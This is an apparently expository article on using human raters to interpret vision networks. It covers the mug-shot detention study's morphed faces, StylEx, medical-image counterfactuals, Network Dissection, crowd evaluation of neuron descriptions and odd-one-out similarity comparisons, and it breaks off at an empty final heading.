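Another 52 raters looked at pairs made with the new network. They used words such as "wider", "rounded", "jaw" and "big", and about 22% of the comments referred to how heavy or full the face looked. The 343 workers then rated real photographs for this feature as well.

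| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw morphed pairs | 54 | 52 |
| Range of predicted detention in published examples | 13% to 41% | 7% to 27% |
| Feature named | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
| How often | Nearly 40% of raters | About 22% of comments |
| R² with the original score | 0.0247 | 0.0384 |
| Change in score per standard deviation | −1.74 points | −2.17 points |

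People with heavier faces have lower scores. Heavy-facedness explains more of the score than grooming does, although raters did not name it until the second round. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the order of discovery depends on how easily people notice a feature as well as on how much it matters to the network. The two features overlap very little, since their combined R² of 0.0603 is close to the sum of their separate values, 0.0631.

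The matching was probably imperfect. The grooming labels in the training data have a reliability of only about 0.34. If the researchers matched on these labels, detained and released defendants with the same label would still differ in true grooming, on average by about two-thirds of the usual difference between the two groups (1 − 0.34 = 0.66). The researchers noticed that some of the new pairs still showed subtle differences in grooming and perhaps in age. More labels per training photograph would have improved the matching.

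Matching also reduces the amount of data. About 5,300 of the 22,696 training arrests ended in detention, so if each detained defendant is matched with one released defendant, the new network could learn from at most about 10,500 different photographs. Each further round would have to match on more features, which would make good matches harder to find. The researchers leave open how many rounds are possible.

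The known determinants explain 22% of the variance in the score, and adding the two new features, grooming and heavy-facedness, raises this to 27%. By the rough estimate in the previous section, about half of the variance is signal that the known determinants don't explain, so the new features account for only about a tenth of that signal. These figures don't show whether either feature is really new or whether it influences judges.

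### What morphing can miss or mix together

Raters can describe only the features that the generator can produce. If it never learned to produce a certain kind of scar, the morphed pairs won't show that kind of scar, even if the network's score depends on it. Good results on standard measures of image quality don't rule this out, because a generator can produce convincing faces while leaving out a rare detail.

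Morphing can also change several features at once. In the published example, the score changes by 28 points from one end of the morph to the other. In real photographs, a difference of one standard deviation in grooming is associated with a difference of only 1.74 points. If the same relationship held in the synthetic faces, grooming would have to change by 28 / 1.74 = 16 standard deviations to account for the whole change, or about 13 after correcting for noise in the labels. Faces don't differ that much in grooming, so other features must be changing too. Raters may easily see some that hardly affect the score and be unable to see others that affect it a great deal.

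The change may not be confined to the face. If two parts of the county had different detention rates and photographed people against different backgrounds, morphing could change the background. The raters' descriptions would then usefully reveal a flaw in the data. A change that takes a different form in each face is less helpful, because raters would have to recognise what the different forms have in common. For example, making two faces look more attractive may involve changing different pixels in each.

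A researcher can check for mixed changes by having raters score the morphed faces on both the known determinants and the newly named features. If perceived age or skin tone differs consistently between the faces in each pair, the raters who described the pairs may have been responding to that difference. This check needs only a few hundred faces, so it is much cheaper than labelling every step of the morphing process.

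### Changing one attribute at a time

StylEx, the method introduced in *Explaining in Style*, deals with both problems. It trains its generator together with an encoder, which converts a real image into a form from which the generator can reconstruct it. The training penalises the generator if the classifier's output for the reconstruction differs from its output for the original, so the generator learns to preserve the details that the classifier uses.

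StylEx finds separate attributes using internal coordinates that each tend to control one visible property, such as the shape of the eyes. A search procedure raises and lowers each coordinate in many images and records how the classifier's output changes. It discards any coordinate that moves the output in the same direction whether raised or lowered. It then selects the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images where changing it has a large effect, and repeats the search on the remaining images.

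To test whether people could recognise the attributes, the researchers showed users two animations of one attribute changing and asked which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers also measured how often they could reverse the classifier's decision by changing up to ten attributes.

| Classifier | Users who chose correctly | Decisions reversed | Decisions reversed when the generator learned without the classifier |
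|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 83% | 83% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 94% | 93% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Cat or dog | 93% | 25% | 16% |
| Diabetic eye disease | – | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows how much a generator can leave out. Without guidance from the classifier, it drew only healthy-looking retinas, so its images could not show signs of disease. For faces, guidance made almost no difference. This is mildly reassuring for the mug-shot study, whose generator learned to imitate photographs. But gender and age are easy to see, and the detention network may respond to something subtler.

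Other users described an attribute in one to four words. For the attribute with the largest effect on perceived age, all of them used the word "glasses". For every attribute but one, all the descriptions had at least one word in common. These users agreed much more than the raters in the mug-shot study, partly because each user had only one change to describe. Morphing instead shows the combined effect of everything that raises the score, so raters have to pick out the parts themselves.

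A different weakness of StylEx is that the classifier's output may depend on a combination of attributes that look unimportant when changed separately. The researchers also didn't have people score real images for the named attributes, so they could show that adding glasses to a picture changes the classifier's output, but not how much of the variation in its outputs for real people comes from glasses. The ratings of real mug shots provide that information, so adding a similar rating step to StylEx could be useful.

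We don't know how well StylEx would work on judges' decisions. Its original classifiers were at least 95% accurate, far more accurate than the mug-shot network. Ludwig and Mullainathan developed their own method for such hard-to-predict outcomes and leave a comparison with existing methods to future research.

### Experts in place of the crowd

Online workers can't name most of what matters in a medical image. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a panel of experts, including clinicians, machine-learning engineers and social scientists, to interpret the attributes that StylEx had found. The clinicians described each attribute, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier. The study covered eight classifiers for photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest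 X-rays. Their AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, so StylEx can at least produce recognisable attributes for classifiers that are well short of perfect.

Some of the attributes were well-known signs of disease. The classifier for cataracts responded to spoke-shaped clouding in the lens, and the one for smoking responded to widened veins in the retina. Others contradicted earlier research. More visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made the classifier for sex more likely to predict that a patient was male, although previous studies had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or in the pigmentation of the retina.

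Thicker eyeliner made another classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. An online worker could have named the eyeliner, but the panel could also explain its effect. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The classifier had apparently learned to use make-up as a sign of age and sex, which would make it unreliable for patients who don't fit the pattern.

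But the panel answers the inkblot objection less well than the crowd did. One ophthalmologist covered both kinds of eye photograph and one radiologist covered the X-rays, so the study can't show whether other specialists would have described the same attributes. Even a simple description can go wrong. Lang and colleagues report in their results section that darker, overexposed X-rays made the classifier more likely to predict an abnormality, but in the summary they attribute this to underexposure. Several raters could resolve this in minutes by comparing pairs of X-rays for brightness.

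### Newer image generators

More recent methods often replace GANs with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) combines a diffusion model with a heatmap method. The combined method first identifies the region that matters most to the classifier, then makes realistic changes there that alter the classifier's decision. An observer therefore learns both where the important feature is and how it has to change. Limiting the change to one region should also reduce irrelevant differences, although this would be a disadvantage for a trait like age that affects the whole face.

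A diffusion model can also act as the classifier. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025), the model reconstructs an image twice, once on the assumption that the patient is healthy and once that the patient is ill, and chooses the diagnosis that gives the smaller error. The reconstructions also show what would have to change in the image for the diagnosis to change. When the model turned an image of a melanoma into a healthy one, for example, the lesion changed colour and intensity. Because the same model classifies and generates the images, there is no separate generator that might leave out features the classifier uses. But this approach explains only the diffusion model, so it can't be used to find out what an existing network, such as the one in the mug-shot study, has learned.

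Better pictures still need people to interpret them. *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining* (2024) used a diffusion model to reveal traces of treatment in chest X-rays that could mislead a classifier, and tested whether readers agreed on them. The readers largely agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.8, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. To find out how much a classifier relies on such traces in practice, a researcher would still need labels for real X-rays to compare with the classifier's scores.

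Researchers could skip the synthetic images and ask a vision-language model, which takes pictures as input and produces text, to suggest differences between real images with high and low scores. They could get hundreds of descriptions with little effort, but many would fit the images only by chance or repeat common stereotypes. Human raters could then score new images for the most promising descriptions without knowing the model's predictions, as the workers on Mechanical Turk did for grooming.

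## Labelling a network's internal units

The mug-shot study used raters to identify what changes the prediction score and did not interpret the network's 2,048 internal numbers. To label one of these numbers, or units, a researcher can show raters the photographs that activate it most and ask them to describe what the photographs have in common or to check a proposed description. This method works with real images, so the researcher doesn't need a generator like the one that made the study's morphed pairs.

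With thousands of units to label, researchers usually let software propose a description for each one and pay raters to check it.

### Network Dissection

One of the first automatic methods came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They merged several existing datasets into a collection called Broden, which covers more than a thousand objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. In most of the images, people had outlined each object and part, so the researchers knew which pixels belonged to a lamp or a cat's leg. They then labelled each unit as follows:

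1. Run all the images through the network and record where in each image the unit is active.
2. Find the level of activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations, and mark the regions above that level.
3. Compare these regions with the outlined regions for every concept.
4. Label the unit with the concept that matches best.

The measure of the match is intersection over union:

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

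Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, because two regions of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area to exceed it.

The researchers then used Mechanical Turk to check the labels for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network they had trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. For each unit, raters saw 15 images in which the regions that most activated it were highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units in earlier research.

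| Layer | Units in the comparison | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels worked best in the fifth layer, where many units respond to whole objects. Units in the first layer respond to simple colours and textures, and the method could only choose labels from Broden, which had too few words for these.

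The table includes only units whose human description a first group of raters had accepted. A second group then judged these descriptions again, which favours the human descriptions because the first group had removed the worst. The selection also means the percentages don't apply to the whole layer. In the fifth layer, raters accepted Network Dissection's labels for about 138 of the 256 units, or 54%.

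Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are the right thing to label. They replaced the 256 units of the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixtures contain the same information, so the rest of the network could be adjusted to give the same answers as before, but the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Individual neurons in this network therefore match nameable concepts much more often than random mixtures do.

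### Why the most active images mislead

The most common way to check a description of a unit is perhaps still to show raters the images that activate the unit most, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). The description's score is the share of these images that fit it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this score ignores weaker activations and doesn't show whether other images that fit the description also activate the unit.

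Suppose a collection of 50,000 images includes 20,000 animals, of which 6,000 are dogs and 50 are dalmatians. A unit has an activation of 1 for every dalmatian and 0 for every other image. The 15 images that activate the unit most are all dalmatians, so raters will agree that "dog" fits every one.

| Description | Share of the 15 images that fit | Share of all fitting images that activate the unit | Correlation with activation |
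|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Dog | 100% | 0.8% | 0.09 |
| Animal | 100% | 0.25% | 0.04 |

Raters give all three descriptions a perfect score, although 99% of dogs don't activate the unit. The last column is the correlation across all 50,000 images between the unit's activation and whether the description fits (1 if it does, 0 if not). This correlation is clearly highest for "dalmatian".

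The most activating images can also make a description too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs but slightly more strongly to dalmatians, the top 15 images may again all be dalmatians. Raters would then accept "dalmatian", which leaves out the other 5,950 dogs. A unit may also respond to two unrelated things. One unit that Oikarinen and colleagues examined was active for both trains and invertebrates. If one of the two things activates such a unit more strongly, the top images may show only that one.

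### Predicting which images activate a unit

Raters can predict which of two new images will activate the unit instead of judging a description. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to compare two ways of showing people what a unit responds to. Participants saw reference images that activated the unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose between two new photographs. After each choice they learned the correct answer.

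In one condition, the reference images were real photographs. In the other, they were synthetic images from feature visualisation, a popular method that adjusts pixels to maximise the unit's activation. The method adds constraints to make the images less noisy, but it doesn't use a generator trained on real images, so the results often look like abstract patterns.

| Reference images | Correct predictions |
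|---|---|
| Several real photographs | 92% |
| Several synthetic images | 82% |
| One real photograph | 73% |
| One synthetic image | 65% |

Without any reference images, participants' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. With real photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. People familiar with neural networks did no better than others. The study was small, with 10 participants in the first experiment and 23 in the second, but the second experiment replicated the main finding. It also supplied the figures for single images.

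These results suggest that a researcher who has made synthetic images for a unit should check whether they help raters more than a few real photographs would. They don't show that real mug shots would have worked better than morphed pairs, because feature visualisation starts from nothing and produces an exaggerated pattern, while a morphed pair shows two realistic faces that are alike in most respects. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* criticises earlier methods more generally, because they may produce images that look unnatural to people or fail to activate the feature they are meant to show.

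The prediction task was also easier than most questions about a unit. Borowski and colleagues chose the new photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations, because they wanted to know how well people could do at best. In the dalmatian example, suppose a participant wrongly believed that the unit responded to all dogs. If the inactive photograph is chosen at random, it shows another dog only 12% of the time. The participant would guess in those cases and be right in all the others, giving an accuracy of 94%. High accuracy therefore shows that people have a rough idea of what activates the unit, but the idea may be far too broad. Pairing dalmatians with other dogs would test whether people know that the unit responds only to dalmatians.

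Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later ran a large study in which raters predicted units' activations from the images that activated them most and least. The main conclusion is the paper's title, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. As Oikarinen and colleagues note, the raters saw no written descriptions, so the study measured how understandable the units were, not which words describe them best.

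### Correlation across all images

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to score written descriptions by their correlation with the unit's activation across all images, as in the last column of the dalmatian table. They published the final version of their study as *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). If aᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, and cᵢ is 1 when the description fits the image and 0 when it doesn't, the correlation is the average over all images of

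(aᵢ − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a) × (cᵢ − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)

Computing the activations costs almost nothing, but people have to supply the labels. Raters saw 15 images at a time and selected those that matched a description, such as "ground beetle", which they could look up if they didn't know the term. Each set of 15 cost 6 cents including the platform's fee, or 0.4 cents per image. Having three raters label all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would cost $600 for one description of one unit.

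The labels were also unreliable, even though the raters were based in the United States and had an approval rating above 98% over more than 10,000 tasks. In a Mechanical Turk test with known answers, about 23% of the labels were wrong. The researchers had estimated that labelling a set of 15 images takes about 15 seconds, or one second per image. When three of the researchers labelled images themselves, they agreed with one another much more than the paid raters did (Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 compared with 0.40), so the task itself can't explain most of the errors.

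An error rate of 23% is especially harmful when few images fit the description. If one rater labelled all 50,000 images for "dalmatian", we would expect about 38 correct yes answers and 11,500 incorrect ones. Even a unit that detects dalmatians perfectly would have activations that correlate with these labels at only 0.04.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost with two techniques, one for choosing the images and one for combining the answers. They report that together these make the evaluation about 40 times cheaper than labelling randomly chosen images and taking a majority vote. In the 2025 preprint, they had claimed a factor of about 150. The preprint's estimates relied on a Mechanical Turk test with 5 units and 300 images for each, in which 13% of the labels were wrong. The final version used 10 units and 600 images for each, so its less impressive figures are probably more accurate.

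### Choosing which images to label

Random sampling works poorly when few images fit the description. A random sample of 180 images from the dalmatian collection has an 84% chance of containing no dalmatians, in which case the correlation cannot be calculated.

Importance sampling chooses informative images more often, then corrects for this. Suppose we draw half of the 180 images from the 50 dalmatians and half from the other 49,950 images, allowing repeats. On each draw, a dalmatian is 500 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample, so we divide its contribution by 500. The other images are about half as likely to be chosen, so they count double. The sample contains 90 dalmatians, which gives an estimated share of (90 / 500) / 180 = 0.1%, the correct value.

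The most informative images are those for which the product in the correlation formula is furthest from zero, for example because the unit is very active and the description fits. But the researcher doesn't know which images fit the description until raters have judged them. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the fit with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They chose 80% of the images using these estimates and 20% at random. The random 20% gives every image some chance of selection and prevents any image from counting more than five times as much as it would in a simple average.

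In their experiments, this reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated samples of 180 images for 2,048 units. For the half of the units whose concept SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% of the true value to 9%. For the 217 units whose concept it could hardly recognise, the error stayed at 27%.

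SigLIP may be worse at recognising untrustworthy-looking or badly groomed faces than dalmatians, so a study of mug shots might gain less from using it. If no suitable model is available, researchers can favour images with extreme activations, which worked less well than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling.

### Combining yes-or-no answers

With several ratings for each image, the usual approach is to take an average or a majority vote. Both ignore how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the description fits. If raters make errors independently at a rate η, the rule is

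odds after the votes = odds before the votes × ((1 − η) / η)^(yes votes − no votes)

The odds before the votes, called the prior, reflect how common the concept is. The study used a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. With an error rate of 23%, each yes vote multiplies the odds by 0.77 / 0.23 = 3.35, and each no vote divides them by the same number. Three yes votes raise the odds to 3.35³ / 19 = 1.97, or a probability of 66%. The table also gives results under the preprint's assumptions.

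| Yes votes out of three | Majority vote | Final version (5% prior, 23% error) | Preprint (1% prior, 13% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fits | 66% | 75% |
| 2 | Fits | 15% | 6% |
| 1 | Doesn't fit | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 | Doesn't fit | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

When only two of three raters say a description fits an image, it probably doesn't, even though a majority vote would accept it. If 50 of 1,000 images show the concept, a majority vote would correctly accept about 43 and wrongly accept about 128, so about three-quarters of the accepted images would not show the concept.

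The researchers found similar errors for priors anywhere from 2% to 20%. They say this is mainly because a correlation doesn't change when all the labels are multiplied by the same number.

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If they did, and were equally likely to be wrong about every image, their Fleiss' kappa couldn't exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)² = 0.29. The actual value was 0.40, so some images probably misled several raters or had the wrong answer recorded. If so, three yes votes are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The researchers tried a model that allows a different error rate for each image, but it did slightly worse, perhaps because even nine ratings are too few to estimate that rate.

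They also tried replacing the fixed prior with SigLIP's estimate for each image. If SigLIP gives a probability of 60%, two yes votes out of three raise it to 83%. But if SigLIP gives 0.1%, even three yes votes raise it only to about 4%. This combination needed the fewest ratings in their tests, but the result depends partly on SigLIP's estimate, and raters can hardly correct an estimate that is wrong and close to 0% or 100%.

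### Comparing methods of description

The main study compared five methods on 100 randomly chosen units in each of two networks trained on ImageNet. One was a 50-layer residual network, the same design as the mug-shot network. The other was a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. Each description cost $2.16 to evaluate, using 180 images and three raters per image, and all 1,000 descriptions cost $2,160.

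Linear Explanations, a method from the same research group, normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but in this comparison it could use only one concept per unit. CLIP-Dissect matches units to concepts using CLIP, an image-and-text model similar to SigLIP. INVERT uses the dataset's own categories. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe the images that most activate a unit, and MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate or edit images to test hypotheses.

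| Method | Residual network, fixed prior | Residual network, SigLIP prior | Transformer, fixed prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

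Linear Explanations has the highest average correlation in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because it was the only method designed to explain the full range of activations. The two methods based on language models focus on the images that activate a unit most strongly, which can make their descriptions too specific. Both methods were also inconsistent. For example, MAIA produced the best description of one unit, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but returned only "Undetermined Selectivity" for others.

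Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than it appears in the table. With the fixed prior, the lead is not statistically significant in either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). It becomes significant only with the SigLIP prior, but the tested version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions. If SigLIP misclassifies wolves as dogs, for example, Linear Explanations may label a wolf-detecting unit "dog", and the prior may then raise the estimated probability that the wolf images show dogs. Using SigLIP 2 for the prior gave similar results, but it is a newer version of the same model and may make the same errors.

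Another test, which didn't depend on raters, used each method's descriptions to find units that could recognise categories in other datasets. Linear Explanations did best here too, with an average AUC of 0.787 for one set of ten categories, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect. On a large collection of scenes, the two were practically equal (0.727 and 0.726).

The comparison with language models may also be out of date. MAIA used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and Describe-and-Dissect used a small open model, Llama 3.1. Better models might write better descriptions, though they would still need to use more than the images that activate a unit most.

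All the correlations are low. Even at 0.245, a description accounts for only about 6% of the variance in a unit's activation. Errors in the labels are partly responsible, but many units also respond to several things that no single phrase covers. However, the transformer had several individual units with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats.

At the same price, checking one description for each of the mug-shot network's 2,048 units would cost about $4,400. But some units may hardly affect the prediction. A standard residual network computes its final probability from a weighted sum of these units' activations. A researcher could therefore multiply each unit's weight by the standard deviation of its activation, and pay raters to check descriptions of only the units with the largest results.

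## Comparing what people and networks find similar

Few units match a single phrase well, and describing them one by one doesn't show how they combine. Researchers can instead measure which images have similar activations across a whole layer and test whether people find the same images similar. They don't have to choose the right units, because the distances between images stay the same when the axes are rotated, as they were in Bau and colleagues' random mixtures.

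People can rate the similarity of two images on a scale, or arrange many images on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. The largest datasets come from the odd-one-out task, in which raters see three images and pick the one least like the other two.

### From choices to a similarity table

*From photos to sketches* compares how people and networks process photographs and drawings. It measures the similarity of two images as the share of trials containing both in which the rater picked the third image as the odd one out. Suppose ten raters judge every triple of four photographs: a dog, a green lizard, a leaf and a hammer.

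| Triple | Raters' picks |
|---|---|
| Dog, lizard, leaf | Leaf 8, dog 2 |
| Dog, lizard, hammer | Hammer 9, lizard 1 |
| Dog, leaf, hammer | Hammer 7, leaf 2, dog 1 |
| Lizard, leaf, hammer | Hammer 8, leaf 1, lizard 1 |

The dog and the lizard appear together in 20 trials. Raters picked the leaf in 8 of these and the hammer in 9, so their similarity is 17/20 = 0.85. The next table gives the raters' similarities for all six pairs, alongside those from an imaginary network that responds strongly to colour.

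| Pair | Picks of the third image | Raters' similarity | Network's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, lizard | 8 + 9 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Lizard, leaf | 2 + 8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Dog, leaf | 0 + 7 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Dog, hammer | 1 + 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Leaf, hammer | 1 + 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Lizard, hammer | 0 + 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

For a real network, a researcher would calculate the last column from the activations, for example as the correlation between two images' lists of activations. Shares of picks and correlations are on different scales, so researchers usually compare only the order of the pairs. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the rank correlation for n pairs is

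1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) = 0.89

Researchers call this comparison representational similarity analysis. The correlation of 0.89 is high mostly because both columns separate the hammer from everything else, which is an easy distinction. The network's most similar pair is the lizard and the leaf, so its odd one out in the first triple would be the dog, while eight of the ten raters picked the leaf.

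We can also count how often the network's odd one out matches a rater's pick. Here it matches 26 of 40 picks, or 65%. No fixed set of answers could match more than 32 picks, so the noise ceiling is 80%.

Whether people judge two images to be similar can depend on the third image shown with them, which a table of averages does not show. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, participants judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin.

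### Fitting dimensions to millions of choices

*Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* used only 45 objects, so it could cover all 14,190 possible triples by giving each participant 330 of them. THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, has 1.06 billion possible triples.

Hebart and colleagues published 4.70 million choices about these objects in 2023, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*. The choices came from 12,340 workers on Mechanical Turk and covered about 0.4% of the possible triples. Each pair of objects appeared about eight times on average, too few to reliably estimate how similar the two objects are.

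The solution is to assume that a short list of properties explains all the choices. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a method that gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of several dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of the product of their weights. For objects i, j and k,

P(k is the odd one out) = e^sim(i, j) / (e^sim(i, j) + e^sim(i, k) + e^sim(j, k))

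The method starts with random weights on dimensions that have no preset meaning. It then adjusts the weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

Suppose that, for the photographs above, it finds two dimensions that look like "animal" and "green". The dog's weights are 2 and 0, the lizard's 1.5 and 1, and the leaf's 0 and 1.5. The similarities are then 3 for dog and lizard, 1.5 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for dog and leaf. The formula gives the leaf a 79% chance of being the odd one out, close to the raters' 80%.

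The weights also show why the leaf is the likely choice. Removing the "animal" dimension lowers its probability to 15%, while removing "green" raises it to 91%. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) removes dimensions one at a time in this way to find which contributed most to each human choice.

Requiring weights to be non-negative and mostly zero favours dimensions that each describe one property, such as being an animal. People can then name each dimension by looking at the images with the highest weights on it, as they would for a unit in a network. If negative weights were allowed, one dimension could cancel another, and many rotated sets of dimensions would fit the choices equally well.

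The number of dimensions depends on the data and the method. Hebart and colleagues found 49 in 2020 from 1.46 million choices, and 66 in 2023 from the larger dataset of 4.70 million. *VICE* (2022) introduced a version of the method that also estimates how uncertain each weight is, which later produced 68 dimensions from the larger dataset. These numbers reflect how much detail the data support, so we shouldn't read them as a count of the properties people use.

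### The same analysis for a network

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this method to VGG-16, a convolutional network that classifies everyday photographs. They used the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer to calculate the network's odd one out in each of 20 million triples of images, then fitted dimensions to these choices as they did to people's.

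| | People | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,854 | 24,102 |
| Choices | 4.7 million | 20 million |
| Dimensions | 68 | 70 |
| Variance in similarity captured | 83% | 84% |
| Dimensions with unclear meaning | 7% | 9% |

Twelve laboratory participants wrote up to five labels for each of the network's dimensions. They saw 30 images in rows, from the highest weights down to about the top third, which reduced the risk of being misled by seeing only extreme images. Two experts then classified the dimensions as semantic (concerning what an object is), visual, mixed or unclear, without knowing which came from the network. The experts agreed on 82% of the dimensions.

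Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network had many more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same difference. Even CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, had a visual bias, though a smaller one.

The human and network similarity tables correlated at 0.55. The best-matching pairs of human and network dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, yet its weights were low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Heatmaps and synthetic images had seemed to confirm the labels people gave such dimensions. The researchers discovered the discrepancy only when they looked for images with a high weight on one dimension of a pair and a low weight on the other.

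Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones determined individual choices. In a sizeable share of triples, people and the network chose the same odd one out, but different dimensions determined the choice. A higher rate of matching choices therefore wouldn't show that the network relies on the properties people use.

To find out which properties matter, researchers can choose triples for which the competing explanations predict different answers. In the example above, they could edit the photograph to make the lizard brown. If the network's odd one out changes from the dog to the leaf while people keep picking the leaf, the network's original choice depended on colour.

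### Language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models and from multimodal models, which also accept images, and fitted 66 interpretable dimensions to them. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and their dimensions included "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models matched human choices better than the language models did.

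This approach needs only a model's answers, so it works even when the activations are secret. But ChatGPT-3.5 accepts only text, so its choices must reflect what it learned from text about the objects. Its dimensions are still human-like, so written knowledge can produce such dimensions, and a multimodal model might rely on the same knowledge once it has recognised an object. In that case, the multimodal model's dimensions may reveal little about which details of the image it uses. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as "not identical to human ones".

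### Retraining towards human similarity

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how closely its image similarities matched people's judgements. The training data and training task mattered much more.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) changes the similarities directly, by fitting a linear transformation of SigLIP's activations to the human odd-one-out choices in THINGS. The transformation stretches, shrinks and mixes the activations but adds no new information about the image. SigLIP's odd one out matched 44.2% of human choices before the transformation and 61.7% after it. Guessing would match 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is 66.7%, so the match rose from about a third of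 the way between guessing and the ceiling to 85% of the way.

Much of the information people use to judge similarity was therefore already in SigLIP's activations but had too little influence on the distances. A low correlation between the human and network similarity tables doesn't show that the network lacks a concept, so researchers should also test whether a simple reweighting of the activations closes the gap on objects not used to fit the weights.

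Muttenthaler and colleagues used the transformed model to label ten million triples of new photographs and retrained other networks to reproduce its similarities. They tested the results against the choices of 473 Prolific workers, with five workers judging each triple.

| Images in the triple | One worker's agreement with the majority of the others | Networks before | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
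| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| One category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

Some networks exceed the human figure because it depends on one worker's noisy choice, while a network's answers are consistent.

Retraining improved the networks most on triples from three different categories. One network had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed them near other animals. Retraining also helped beyond similarity tasks, improving image classification in 32 of 40 tests that provided only one labelled example per category.

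But retraining produces a different network, and its more familiar dimensions don't explain the original's predictions. If the original may have learned something people don't know, retraining could even remove it. Researchers should therefore interpret the original network first.

### Dimensions nobody can name

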